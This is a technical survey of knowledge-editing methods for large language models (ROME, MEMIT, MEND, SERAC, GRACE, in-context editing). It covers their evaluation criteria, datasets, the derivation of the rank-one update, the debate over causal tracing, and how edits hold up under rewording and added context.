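# Knowledge editing in neural networks: robustness, formal guarantees and transfer

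## What is knowledge editing, and what counts as a successful edit?

Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact or behaviour in a trained neural network without retraining all of it. Most research is on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn facts from their training text and keep repeating them after the facts have changed.

The British prime minister has become the field's standard example, partly because the office changes hands so often. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model from 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces Johnson with Rishi Sunak. The latest change came on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer (McElroy, *Andy Burnham appointed UK prime minister to refresh government*,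 2026). A model whose training ended before that day will still name Starmer. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and the edit as a change to the object: (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham).

Retraining the model would fix the error, but it is too expensive to do for a single change of office. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of the language model LLaMA at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than 2.4 million dollars.

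The obvious way to use less compute is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on the corrected sentence alone. The problem is overfitting. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on one false fact at a time. Afterwards, the model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for the edited subject. For similar subjects, which the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable than the new one in only 10.3% of tests, down from 83.0% before the edit. The equivalent here would be a model that also names Burnham as the leader of France and Japan.

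So the task has two halves. Write $f_0$ for the original model, $f_e$ for the edited one, and $(x_e, y_e)$ for the edit prompt and its new answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, require that

$$f_e(x)=\begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in the scope of the edit}\\ f_0(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is outside it.}\end{cases}$$

The difficult part of this definition is "scope". The question "Who was prime minister in 2025?" closely resembles the edit prompt, but its answer should stay Starmer. Other questions are in scope but need an answer other than $y_e$. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking where Boris Johnson is prime minister, which should be answered with a country. The upper line of the definition therefore fits little beyond rewordings of the edit prompt.

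### The parts of a transformer that matter for editing

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those so far. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its hidden vector, and passes through a stack of layers that revise it. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that many editing papers use, has 48 layers; GPT-J has 28. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden vector of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

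$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The two weight matrices are the parts that matter for editing. $W_{fc}$ helps produce an intermediate vector, the key, and $W_{proj}$ turns that key into an output, the value. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden vector into a probability for every possible next token. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), and most methods that edit weights change the weights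 in these blocks.

### Four families of method

Locate-then-edit methods look for the layers most responsible for a fact and change the weights there. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens until the model lost the answer, then restored hidden vectors one at a time to see which brought it back. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had a decisive effect at the last token of the subject ("Kingdom" in the running example). Their method, ROME, alters $W_{proj}$ in one such layer so that the key for "United Kingdom" returns a value leading to "Andy Burnham". They presented ROME as a tool for studying where models store facts and warned that it edits only one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and edits thousands of facts at once.

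A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weight changes for another network. The best known in editing is MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues built around the fine-tuning gradient, the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, that gradient has 100 million entries, far too many to feed into a small network. But for a single token, it is the product of two vectors of 10,000 numbers each. MEND transforms these vectors and multiplies the results to produce a weight change. It learns to turn the crude gradient into a targeted change by training on many sample edits. After each edit, a penalty applies if the edited model gives the new answer a low probability on a related prompt, or if the model's predictions on an unrelated prompt have changed. MEND must be trained separately for each base model.

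Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add separate components. SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) stores a list of edits as text. A small classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of any edit. If the probability is at least one half, a second small model answers using the relevant edit; otherwise the base model answers. GRACE (Hartvigsen et al.) works at one layer inside the network. It stores the hidden vector of each corrected prompt, along with a replacement output and a radius. When a new prompt's vector falls within the radius of a stored vector, GRACE uses the stored output. A larger radius covers more rewordings but also more unrelated questions. WISE copies one feed-forward matrix, trains only the copy on the edits, and sends a prompt through the copy when the two matrices' outputs for that prompt differ enough.

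In-context editing changes only the prompt. The simplest version, which *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes, puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. A fuller version, IKE, adds three kinds of worked example: some restate the new fact, some reword the question, and some show a neighbouring fact that should not change, such as London being the capital. In-context editing works even on models available only through a company's interface, but every query must include the extra text.

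Choosing the examples involves a trade-off between making the edit and protecting neighbouring facts. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a selector rewarded only for successful edits tended to discard the examples that protect neighbouring facts. With this selector, Llama-3.2-3B gave the new answer in 87.1% of cases but kept its answers about neighbouring facts in only 41.0%. With the paper's own selector, which was trained with penalties for changing those neighbouring answers, the figures were 91.1% and 63.4%.

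In-context editing is similar to retrieval, which fetches stored text and places it in the prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, retrieval is meant to supplement what a model has learned, while an edit is meant to override part of it and leave the rest unchanged. This distinction is less clear in practice, and retrieval is a strong alternative to editing. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a simple retrieval baseline outperformed every weight-editing method they tried, in every condition they tested.

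### Four criteria for success

Mitchell and colleagues judged MEND's edits by three criteria: reliability, generality and locality. Yao and colleagues added portability in 2023. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) includes a similar criterion, the use of new knowledge in complex reasoning, among the three aims in its definition of editing. For the running example, one test of each criterion might look like this.

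| Criterion | Test prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Andy Burnham |
| Generality | Who is the UK PM? | Andy Burnham |
| Locality | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | Of which city was the UK prime minister once mayor? | Manchester |

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the very prompt used for the edit; many papers call it efficacy or success rate. Generality is how often the new answer survives a rewording. Portability is how often the model draws the right conclusion from the edited fact. For $n$ test prompts $x_i$ with wanted answers $y_i$, all three are the same average,

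$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[f_e(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Only the prompts differ.

Locality, or specificity, replaces $y_i$ with $f_0(x_i)$, the unedited model's own answer. It measures whether the edit leaves answers unchanged, even wrong ones, so a model that placed the capital in Leeds before the edit must still place it there afterwards to keep its score. The score also depends heavily on the choice of prompt. Mitchell and colleagues' example was a question about Lionel Messi's team, which an edit about prime ministers is unlikely to disturb. A question about the French president would be a harder test.

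Portability needs more care than the other criteria, because a model can fail a portability test even when the edit worked, if it never learned a second fact that the question requires, such as that Burnham was mayor of Manchester. Yao and colleagues therefore kept only linking facts that the model could already supply. Their portability tests also cover aliases of the subject ("Britain") and reversed questions ("Which country does Andy Burnham lead?"). Papers divide these criteria differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, for example, include questions that depend logically on the edited fact under generality, so their definition of generality is broader than the one in the table.

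Most early experiments made one edit, tested it, and restored the original weights before making the next. In real use, a model usually needs several edits that all stay in place. When a new prime minister appoints a cabinet, for example, someone maintaining a model could enter all the ministers in one calculation, which is called batch editing, or enter each one as they are announced, which is called sequential editing. In sequential editing, every edit after the first is applied to a model that earlier edits have already changed.

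Editing methods vary widely in speed. The MEMIT paper timed 10,000 edits to GPT-J at 98 seconds with MEND and about 12.3 hours with ROME. MEND's figure excludes the time to train the editor, which took Yao and colleagues more than seven hours.

### Three standard datasets

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a set of questions and answers that editing researchers borrowed from earlier work. One item concerns the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank. It has an edit question ("What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?"), the answer 1958, a clumsy rewording that asks about "the date for the launch", and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The facts are true, so a model may know some of them already: the unedited GPT-2 XL got 22.2% of the edit questions right in Meng and colleagues' test.

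Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 items, to make the test harder. Its edits are false, such as one that changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. That item includes two rewordings, plus ten prompts about other institutions that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society, to check whether the edit has also changed the model's answers about them. It also includes openings for the model to continue, one of which is about how to reach the university's headquarters. If the edit worked, the continuation should describe Scottish surroundings.

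MQuAKE, from Zhong and colleagues, tests whether a model answers correctly when a question depends on the consequences of an edit. Each item asks about a chain of two to four facts, in three different wordings. In one item, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model is then asked which city houses the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. The edits change the correct answer from Emeryville, where Andrew Stanton's employer Pixar is based, to Beijing, the new home of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow. The main part of the dataset has 9,218 such invented cases. Another 1,868 use real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as the change of British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall, so the dataset suits GPT-J better than other models.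 Before any edit, Vicuna-7B could recall every fact in the chain for only 62.4% of the invented cases they tested.

### Why every score needs its rule

Percentages in this field are hard to interpret without the scoring rule, so from here on this report gives the rule with each figure. Yao and colleagues compared methods on GPT-J with zsRE, making one edit at a time. They counted an edit as successful on reliability and generality if the model's top-ranked answer was the new one, and on locality if its prediction had not changed.

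| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 54.7% | 49.2% | 37.2% |
| ROME | 99.2% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| MEND | 98.2% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| SERAC | 90.2% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| IKE | 100.0% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

These results depend heavily on the test setup, though they make the problem look close to solved, apart from in-context editing's effect on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning, which did poorly here, reached 99.6% reliability on zsRE when Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL. They also reported a specificity of 24.2% for ROME on that dataset, against the 99.2% above. The two tests used different models and different scoring rules. Meng and colleagues counted correct answers to the unrelated questions, and GPT-2 XL got only 24.2% of them right even before editing.

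CounterFact's usual rule is looser and counts an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. If an edit changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow, a model that answers "Istanbul" still passes as long as it gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara. On MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues credit an item when the model answers any one of its three wordings correctly, whereas *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) also reports accuracy with each wording scored separately. A model that got exactly one wording right in every item would score 100% by the first count and 33% by the second. Some evaluations also use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer when scoring each next word, so the model's earlier mistakes don't affect its later predictions.

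## How does a weight edit store a new fact?

ROME and MEMIT treat $W_{proj}$, the matrix that turns keys into values, as a memory. The key identifies a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and the value encodes the model's information about that subject. Below, $W$ stands for $W_{proj}$ in the layer that an editor changes.

### A matrix as a memory

The idea goes back to work by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in 1972. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the matching values as the columns of $V$. Storing them means choosing $W$ so that $WK$ comes as close as possible to $V$. When there are too many pairs for an exact fit, the usual choice is the $W$ with the smallest total squared error $\|WK-V\|^2$. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

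$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

Training adjusts a transformer's matrices to predict text, without any explicit list of keys and values. Meng and colleagues nevertheless assumed that the trained $W$ is the best fit to some unknown $K$ and $V$. This assumption is convenient because $V$ drops out of the calculation, leaving only $KK^\top$, which is easy to estimate from ordinary text.

Such a memory stores all its facts in the same weights, so changing $W$ for one key also changes the output for most other keys. An edit has to set the output for one key while changing the other outputs as little as possible.

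### Causal tracing

To decide which matrix to change and at which word to read the key, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, their method of adding noise to the subject and then restoring hidden vectors. It runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". During the clean run they save every hidden vector. In the corrupted run, the noise on the subject's tokens is three times as large as the natural spread of token vectors. The last run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a single saved vector, at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

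$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one layer-15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

A hidden vector mixes the contributions of attention and feed-forward blocks, so they then restored the two kinds separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. They also restored a hidden vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then recovered almost nothing, while vectors from higher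 layers worked about as well as before. This is consistent with the middle feed-forward blocks looking up the fact, because a vector from above those blocks would already contain the result of the lookup, whereas one from below would not.

These are averages, and individual facts can look different. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### The key and the new value

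ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the feed-forward effect. To get the key for the running example, it feeds the model text that ends in "United Kingdom" and records the input to $W$ at "Kingdom". Earlier words influence this vector, so ROME's implementation averages it over 20 random openings of five or ten tokens each. Without these openings, the method's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

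Words after the subject don't affect the key, because a model like GPT-2 processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. "The United Kingdom's head of government is" and "The United Kingdom's capital is" therefore produce the same key at "Kingdom", and the edited matrix returns the same new value for both. That value has to make the model complete the first prompt with "Andy Burnham" and still complete the second with "London".

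ROME finds the value by gradient descent, with all weights frozen. It replaces the block's output at "Kingdom" with a trial vector $z$, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts $z$ for up to 20 steps to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z\big(o^*\mid x_j+p\big)\;+\;D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big).$$

Here $p$ is the edit prompt, $x_j$ is one of the random openings and $o^*$ is the new answer. The first term shrinks as "Andy Burnham" becomes more probable. The second measures how far the model's predictions have moved on the prompt $p'$, "United Kingdom is a", and so penalises a value that changes what kind of thing the subject is. Such drift occurred in GPT-2 XL, which wrote about Liberty Island as a university campus after a form of fine-tuning had edited the island's location to Scotland.

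### Deriving the update

Write $k$ for the key, $v$ for the value that gradient descent found, and $r = v - Wk$ for the residual, the difference between the value wanted and the value the old matrix returns. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old memories as well as possible while returning $v$ exactly for $k$:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat WK-V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk=v.$$

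The standard tool for a problem with an exact condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $a$ that enforces $\hat Wk=v$. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|\hat WK-V\|^2-a^\top(\hat Wk-v)$ to zero gives

$$\hat WKK^\top = VK^\top + ak^\top.$$

The original matrix satisfies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$ by assumption. Subtracting this removes the unknown values:

$$(\hat W-W)\,KK^\top = ak^\top.$$

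Let $C$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. $KK^\top$ is the same matrix multiplied by the number of keys, and $a$ can absorb that factor. If $C$ has an inverse, the change is $\Delta W = ak^\top C^{-1}$. The condition at $k$ requires $\Delta W k = r$, which fixes $a = r/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$. So

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The row vector $k^\top C^{-1}$ measures how much of the edited key an input contains, and that much of $r$ is added to the matrix's output. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys taken from Wikipedia articles, using every token, not just subject names. A whole edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds.

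The derivation assumes that $W$ was already a least-squares optimum, which is hard to believe of a matrix trained for something else. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) derives the same update without assuming anything about how $W$ came about. It finds the change to $W$ that returns $v$ at $k$ and adds the least variance to the matrix's output on other inputs, which requires only $C$.

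In 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each applied separately, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for 100.0% of edit prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the true answer was more probable than the new object in 75.4% of tests, down from 78.1% before editing.

### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to see what the formula does. Take

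$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The old matrix returns every key unchanged, so $(1,1)$ gives $(1,1)$. The edit should make it give $(3,1)$. The entries of $C$ mean that ordinary keys are larger along the first axis than along the second: their mean square is 4 on one and 1 on the other. Then $k^\top C^{-1}=(0.25,\,1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k=1.25$, so

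$$\Delta W=\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the update by $k$ gives $(2,0)$, exactly the residual. Most of the change is in the second column, which acts on the axis where ordinary keys tend to have smaller components. An update that ignored $C$ would be $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. It is also exact at $k$, but its mean squared effect on ordinary keys is 5, compared with 3.2 for ROME's.

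For any other key $k'$, the edit adds the same vector $r$, scaled by

$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

This is the propagation fraction, the share of the edit that also reaches $k'$. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) define it to study translations in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, calling it the "key-space propagation scalar", but it applies equally to a rewording or an unrelated question.

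| Key $k'$ | Propagation fraction | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 100% | (2, 0) |
| (0.8, 1) | 96% | (1.92, 0) |
| (1, 0.8) | 84% | (1.68, 0) |
| (1, −0.25) | 0% | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −60% | (−1.2, 0) |

The keys $(0.8, 1)$ and $(1, 0.8)$ are the same Euclidean distance from $(1,1)$, but the edit affects one more than the other because $C$ gives the second axis more weight. The fraction of the residual that a key receives can be negative, which pushes the output away from the new value. It can also exceed 100%, as with the key $(2,2)$, which gets twice the residual. The fraction should be close to 100% for a rewording and close to zero for an unrelated subject.

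### MEMIT: many edits and several layers

ROME's exact condition covers a single key. For a batch of edits, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* replaces the condition with a compromise, in which errors on the new pairs and errors on the old ones count towards one total. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $V_1$, MEMIT minimises

$$\|\hat WK-V\|^2+\|\hat WK_1-V_1\|^2.$$

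The same steps as before, setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation for the old matrix, lead to

$$\Delta W=RK_1^\top\big(\lambda C+K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $R=V_1-WK_1$ are the residuals. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of old memories against new ones. A typical value is 15,000, which amounts to treating the layer as if it already held 15,000 average keys.

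With a single edit in the two-dimensional example, this compromise means that MEMIT's formula delivers only 56% of the residual at the edited key when $\lambda=1$. It delivers 99% when $\lambda=0.01$, and the update approaches ROME's as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. With many edits, each key also receives part of the residuals meant for other keys, and the amount depends on how much the keys overlap.

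*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places several methods on this scale. Giving the new pairs unlimited weight makes the edits exact, as in ROME. Giving the old pairs unlimited weight leads to AlphaEdit, a later method that confines changes to directions the old keys don't use. MEMIT lies between the two.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers, which in GPT-J runs from layer 3 to layer 8. It first finds the hidden vector $z_i$ that would produce the new answer for edit $i$ if it appeared at the subject's last token after the top layer of the range, $L$. Then it works upwards. At layer $l$, the residual it asks the matrix to add is

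$$r_i^{l}=\frac{z_i-h_i^{L}}{L-l+1},$$

where $h_i^L$ is the current hidden vector at the top of the range. Layer 3 takes on a sixth of the gap. MEMIT then runs the model again, because the change has altered what every later layer receives, and asks layer 4 for a fifth of what remains. Layer 8 gets whatever is left. If an early layer falls short, as the compromise formula more or less ensures, later layers can make up some of the difference.

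After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT made the new object more probable than the old one for 98.9% of edit prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable than the new object in 73.7% of tests, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, though repeated updates have problems of their own. With small numbers of edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on rewordings but slightly worse on neighbouring facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* attributes this to ROME's requirement that the edited weights produce the new value exactly.

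### What the algebra guarantees

ROME's edited matrix provably returns $v$ when its input is exactly $k$. Of all the matrices that do this, it also provably changes the output least, on average, over keys distributed like the sample used to compute $C$. MEMIT minimizes the weighted total error instead, so it doesn't guarantee that the edited matrix returns exactly the target value for each key.

The edit is not guaranteed to apply in full even to the edit prompt, because ROME's $k$ is an average over random openings and the key in an actual sentence will differ from it a little. The propagation fraction determines how much of the edit applies to that key, but the formula does not determine where real keys fall.

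If a paraphrase changes only the words after the subject, its key at the subject's last token is identical and the edit applies in full. But a paraphrase can also put different words before the subject ("Who is prime minister of the United Kingdom?") or name the subject differently ("Britain"). The derivation doesn't show that the propagation fraction is near 100% for the keys these sentences produce. The fraction depends on what the model learned in training, so it has to be measured.

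Even when the edited matrix outputs $v$, the model may still give the wrong answer. Gradient descent chose $v$ because, with the edit prompt and its random openings, the later layers turned it into "Andy Burnham". In another sentence, those layers combine $v$ with different surrounding words, and no theorem guarantees that they will produce the same answer, or the right one if the question calls for a different answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compare editing to an adversarial attack, which makes a tiny, meaningless change to an input to force a chosen output. They argue that nothing in the objective stops the search from finding a similar shortcut instead of a value that represents the new fact. This criticism applies to the objective above because, apart from the term that guards against drift, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ rewards only the probability of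 one answer.

### Does tracing find the right layer to edit?

The name "locate-then-edit" suggests that tracing shows where to edit. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to rewordings around layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that the middle layers store the facts.

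That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. If facts are stored where tracing locates them, an edit should succeed more fully at a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact. They measured success by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

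Contrary to expectation, a larger tracing effect did not go with greater edit success. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits at the layers ROME and MEMIT use also worked for many facts whose strongest tracing effects were in other layers.

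This result calls for some caution because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held up on harder measures. For rewordings, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing added at most 3.2 points to the prediction of success on the edit prompt, and that was on an artificial task built to resemble tracing, in which the model had to recall a fact from a noisy subject.

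Hase and colleagues' explanation is that information builds up gradually across layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, there is little point in tracing each fact to choose its layer. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

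Makelov and colleagues replied with a more specific mechanism. A feed-forward matrix turns a long key into a much shorter output. One they studied maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its input have no effect on its output. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum may differ along one of these directions. Another direction may be able to push the model towards "Rome", even though ordinary prompts never vary along it. An intervention along the sum of the two uses the first to tell the subjects apart and the second to change the answer, which creates a pathway that the model does not normally use.

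They found interventions of this kind in factual recall. Changing one direction in a feed-forward layer could switch the model's answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the silent part. Replacing all of the layer's activations with those from the other prompt had a negligible effect, although this should have easily switched the answer if the layer carried the fact. They then showed that ROME edits across a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers are approximately equivalent to a closely related intervention. This shows why an edit can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, since the layer's keys only need to identify the subject and its output only needs to be able to influence the answer. It does not prove that every ROME edit works through a dormant pathway.

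So a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores anything. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness, a behaviour that earlier work had traced to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in Alpaca-7B. The best possible edit to those 16 heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning that was not restricted to particular heads. The best possible edit to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked as well. Of 24 randomly chosen single heads, five were enough on their own. Truthfulness is not a stored fact and attention heads are not feed-forward matrices, so the experiment bears more on ROME's inference from a successful edit to a storage location than on ROME itself.

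Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, mostly by averaging over many facts. *Moir* (2026) picks the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect in each model, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Layers chosen for one version of a model may therefore not suit the next. Traces for single facts look unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three wordings about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. This is only an anecdote, but a method that picks one layer per fact would have to choose among the three.

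Some evidence does favor choosing layers by tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, a model that handles images as well as text. On the paper's stricter test of generality, layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0%, against 70.9% for always editing the last three. But late layers are a weak baseline, and the comparison did not include a fixed choice among the early-to-middle layers, which Hase and colleagues recommended.

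The simplest way to avoid the dispute is to test the edits directly. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, and edits there worked best. The best range of layers only partly overlapped with the traced range, so they chose the layers for each model by measuring how well edits worked.

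## Does an edit hold when the wording or context changes?

Choosing layers by how well the edits work is only as reliable as the test of those edits, and most tests use the edit prompt or a close rewording of it. But someone asking a chatbot about the prime minister may mention Keir Starmer first, object to the answer, or ask whether Andy Burnham really holds the office. The experiments below start with rewordings and move further from the edit prompt at each step. A common failure is that the edited model goes back to the old answer.

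### Rewordings

By CounterFact's usual probability rule, ROME succeeded on 96.4% of rewordings in GPT-2 XL. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, measured 46.7% with the same editor, model and dataset. Scoring probably accounts for much of the gap. Their unedited models scored below 1% on the edit prompts, which suggests that a model had to produce the new answer and not just rank it above the old one. They found a similar drop in Qwen3-8B, a newer model:

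| Editor (Qwen3-8B, CounterFact) | Edit prompt | Rewording | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.3% | 100% |
| ROME | 99.5% | 46.1% | 99.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 45.0% | 99.8% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 2.3% | 100.0% |
| IBKE | 91.7% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| IBKE with extra training data | 96.3% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

GRACE did no better on rewordings than the unedited model, so its stored vectors matched the edit prompts and almost nothing else. Results also depend on the base model. In GPT-J, ROME reached 83.8% on rewordings, which fits the earlier point that how well an edit carries over to a new wording depends on how close the model's keys for the two wordings are.

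Chen and colleagues propose their own remedy, IBKE. Like MEND, it trains a network to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change, but it first compresses the gradient into a small intermediate representation to discard details that matter only for one wording. On CounterFact, IBKE scored about nine points higher than ROME on rewordings but 22 points lower on locality. The large improvement came from adding a small amount of extra data to the training set. The same addition also helped older methods, raising SERAC from 41.6% to 76.0% on rewordings, so the data may matter more than the compression.

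### Text before the question

An edit can also fail when other text comes before the prompt, even if the prompt's wording stays the same. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a dataset called CHED to measure this. Starting from 21,782 CounterFact edits, they searched Wikidata for entities linked to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They kept names that were rare in the dataset and close in meaning to the subject or answer they were linked to, then had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words around each. For an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, one sentence is about FIBA, which governs international basketball. Other sentences name the subject or one of the answers directly.

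Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits with each method and had the model generate up to 50 tokens. They counted an edit as successful only if the text included the new answer and never mentioned the old one. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including CoRE, the remedy they propose.

| Preceding sentence | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
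| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Related to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Related to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

A single sentence naming the old answer roughly halved MEMIT's success rate. An unedited model produced the new answer 40.1% of the time when the prompt named it, so any test that includes the new answer in its prompt will overstate what the edit achieved.

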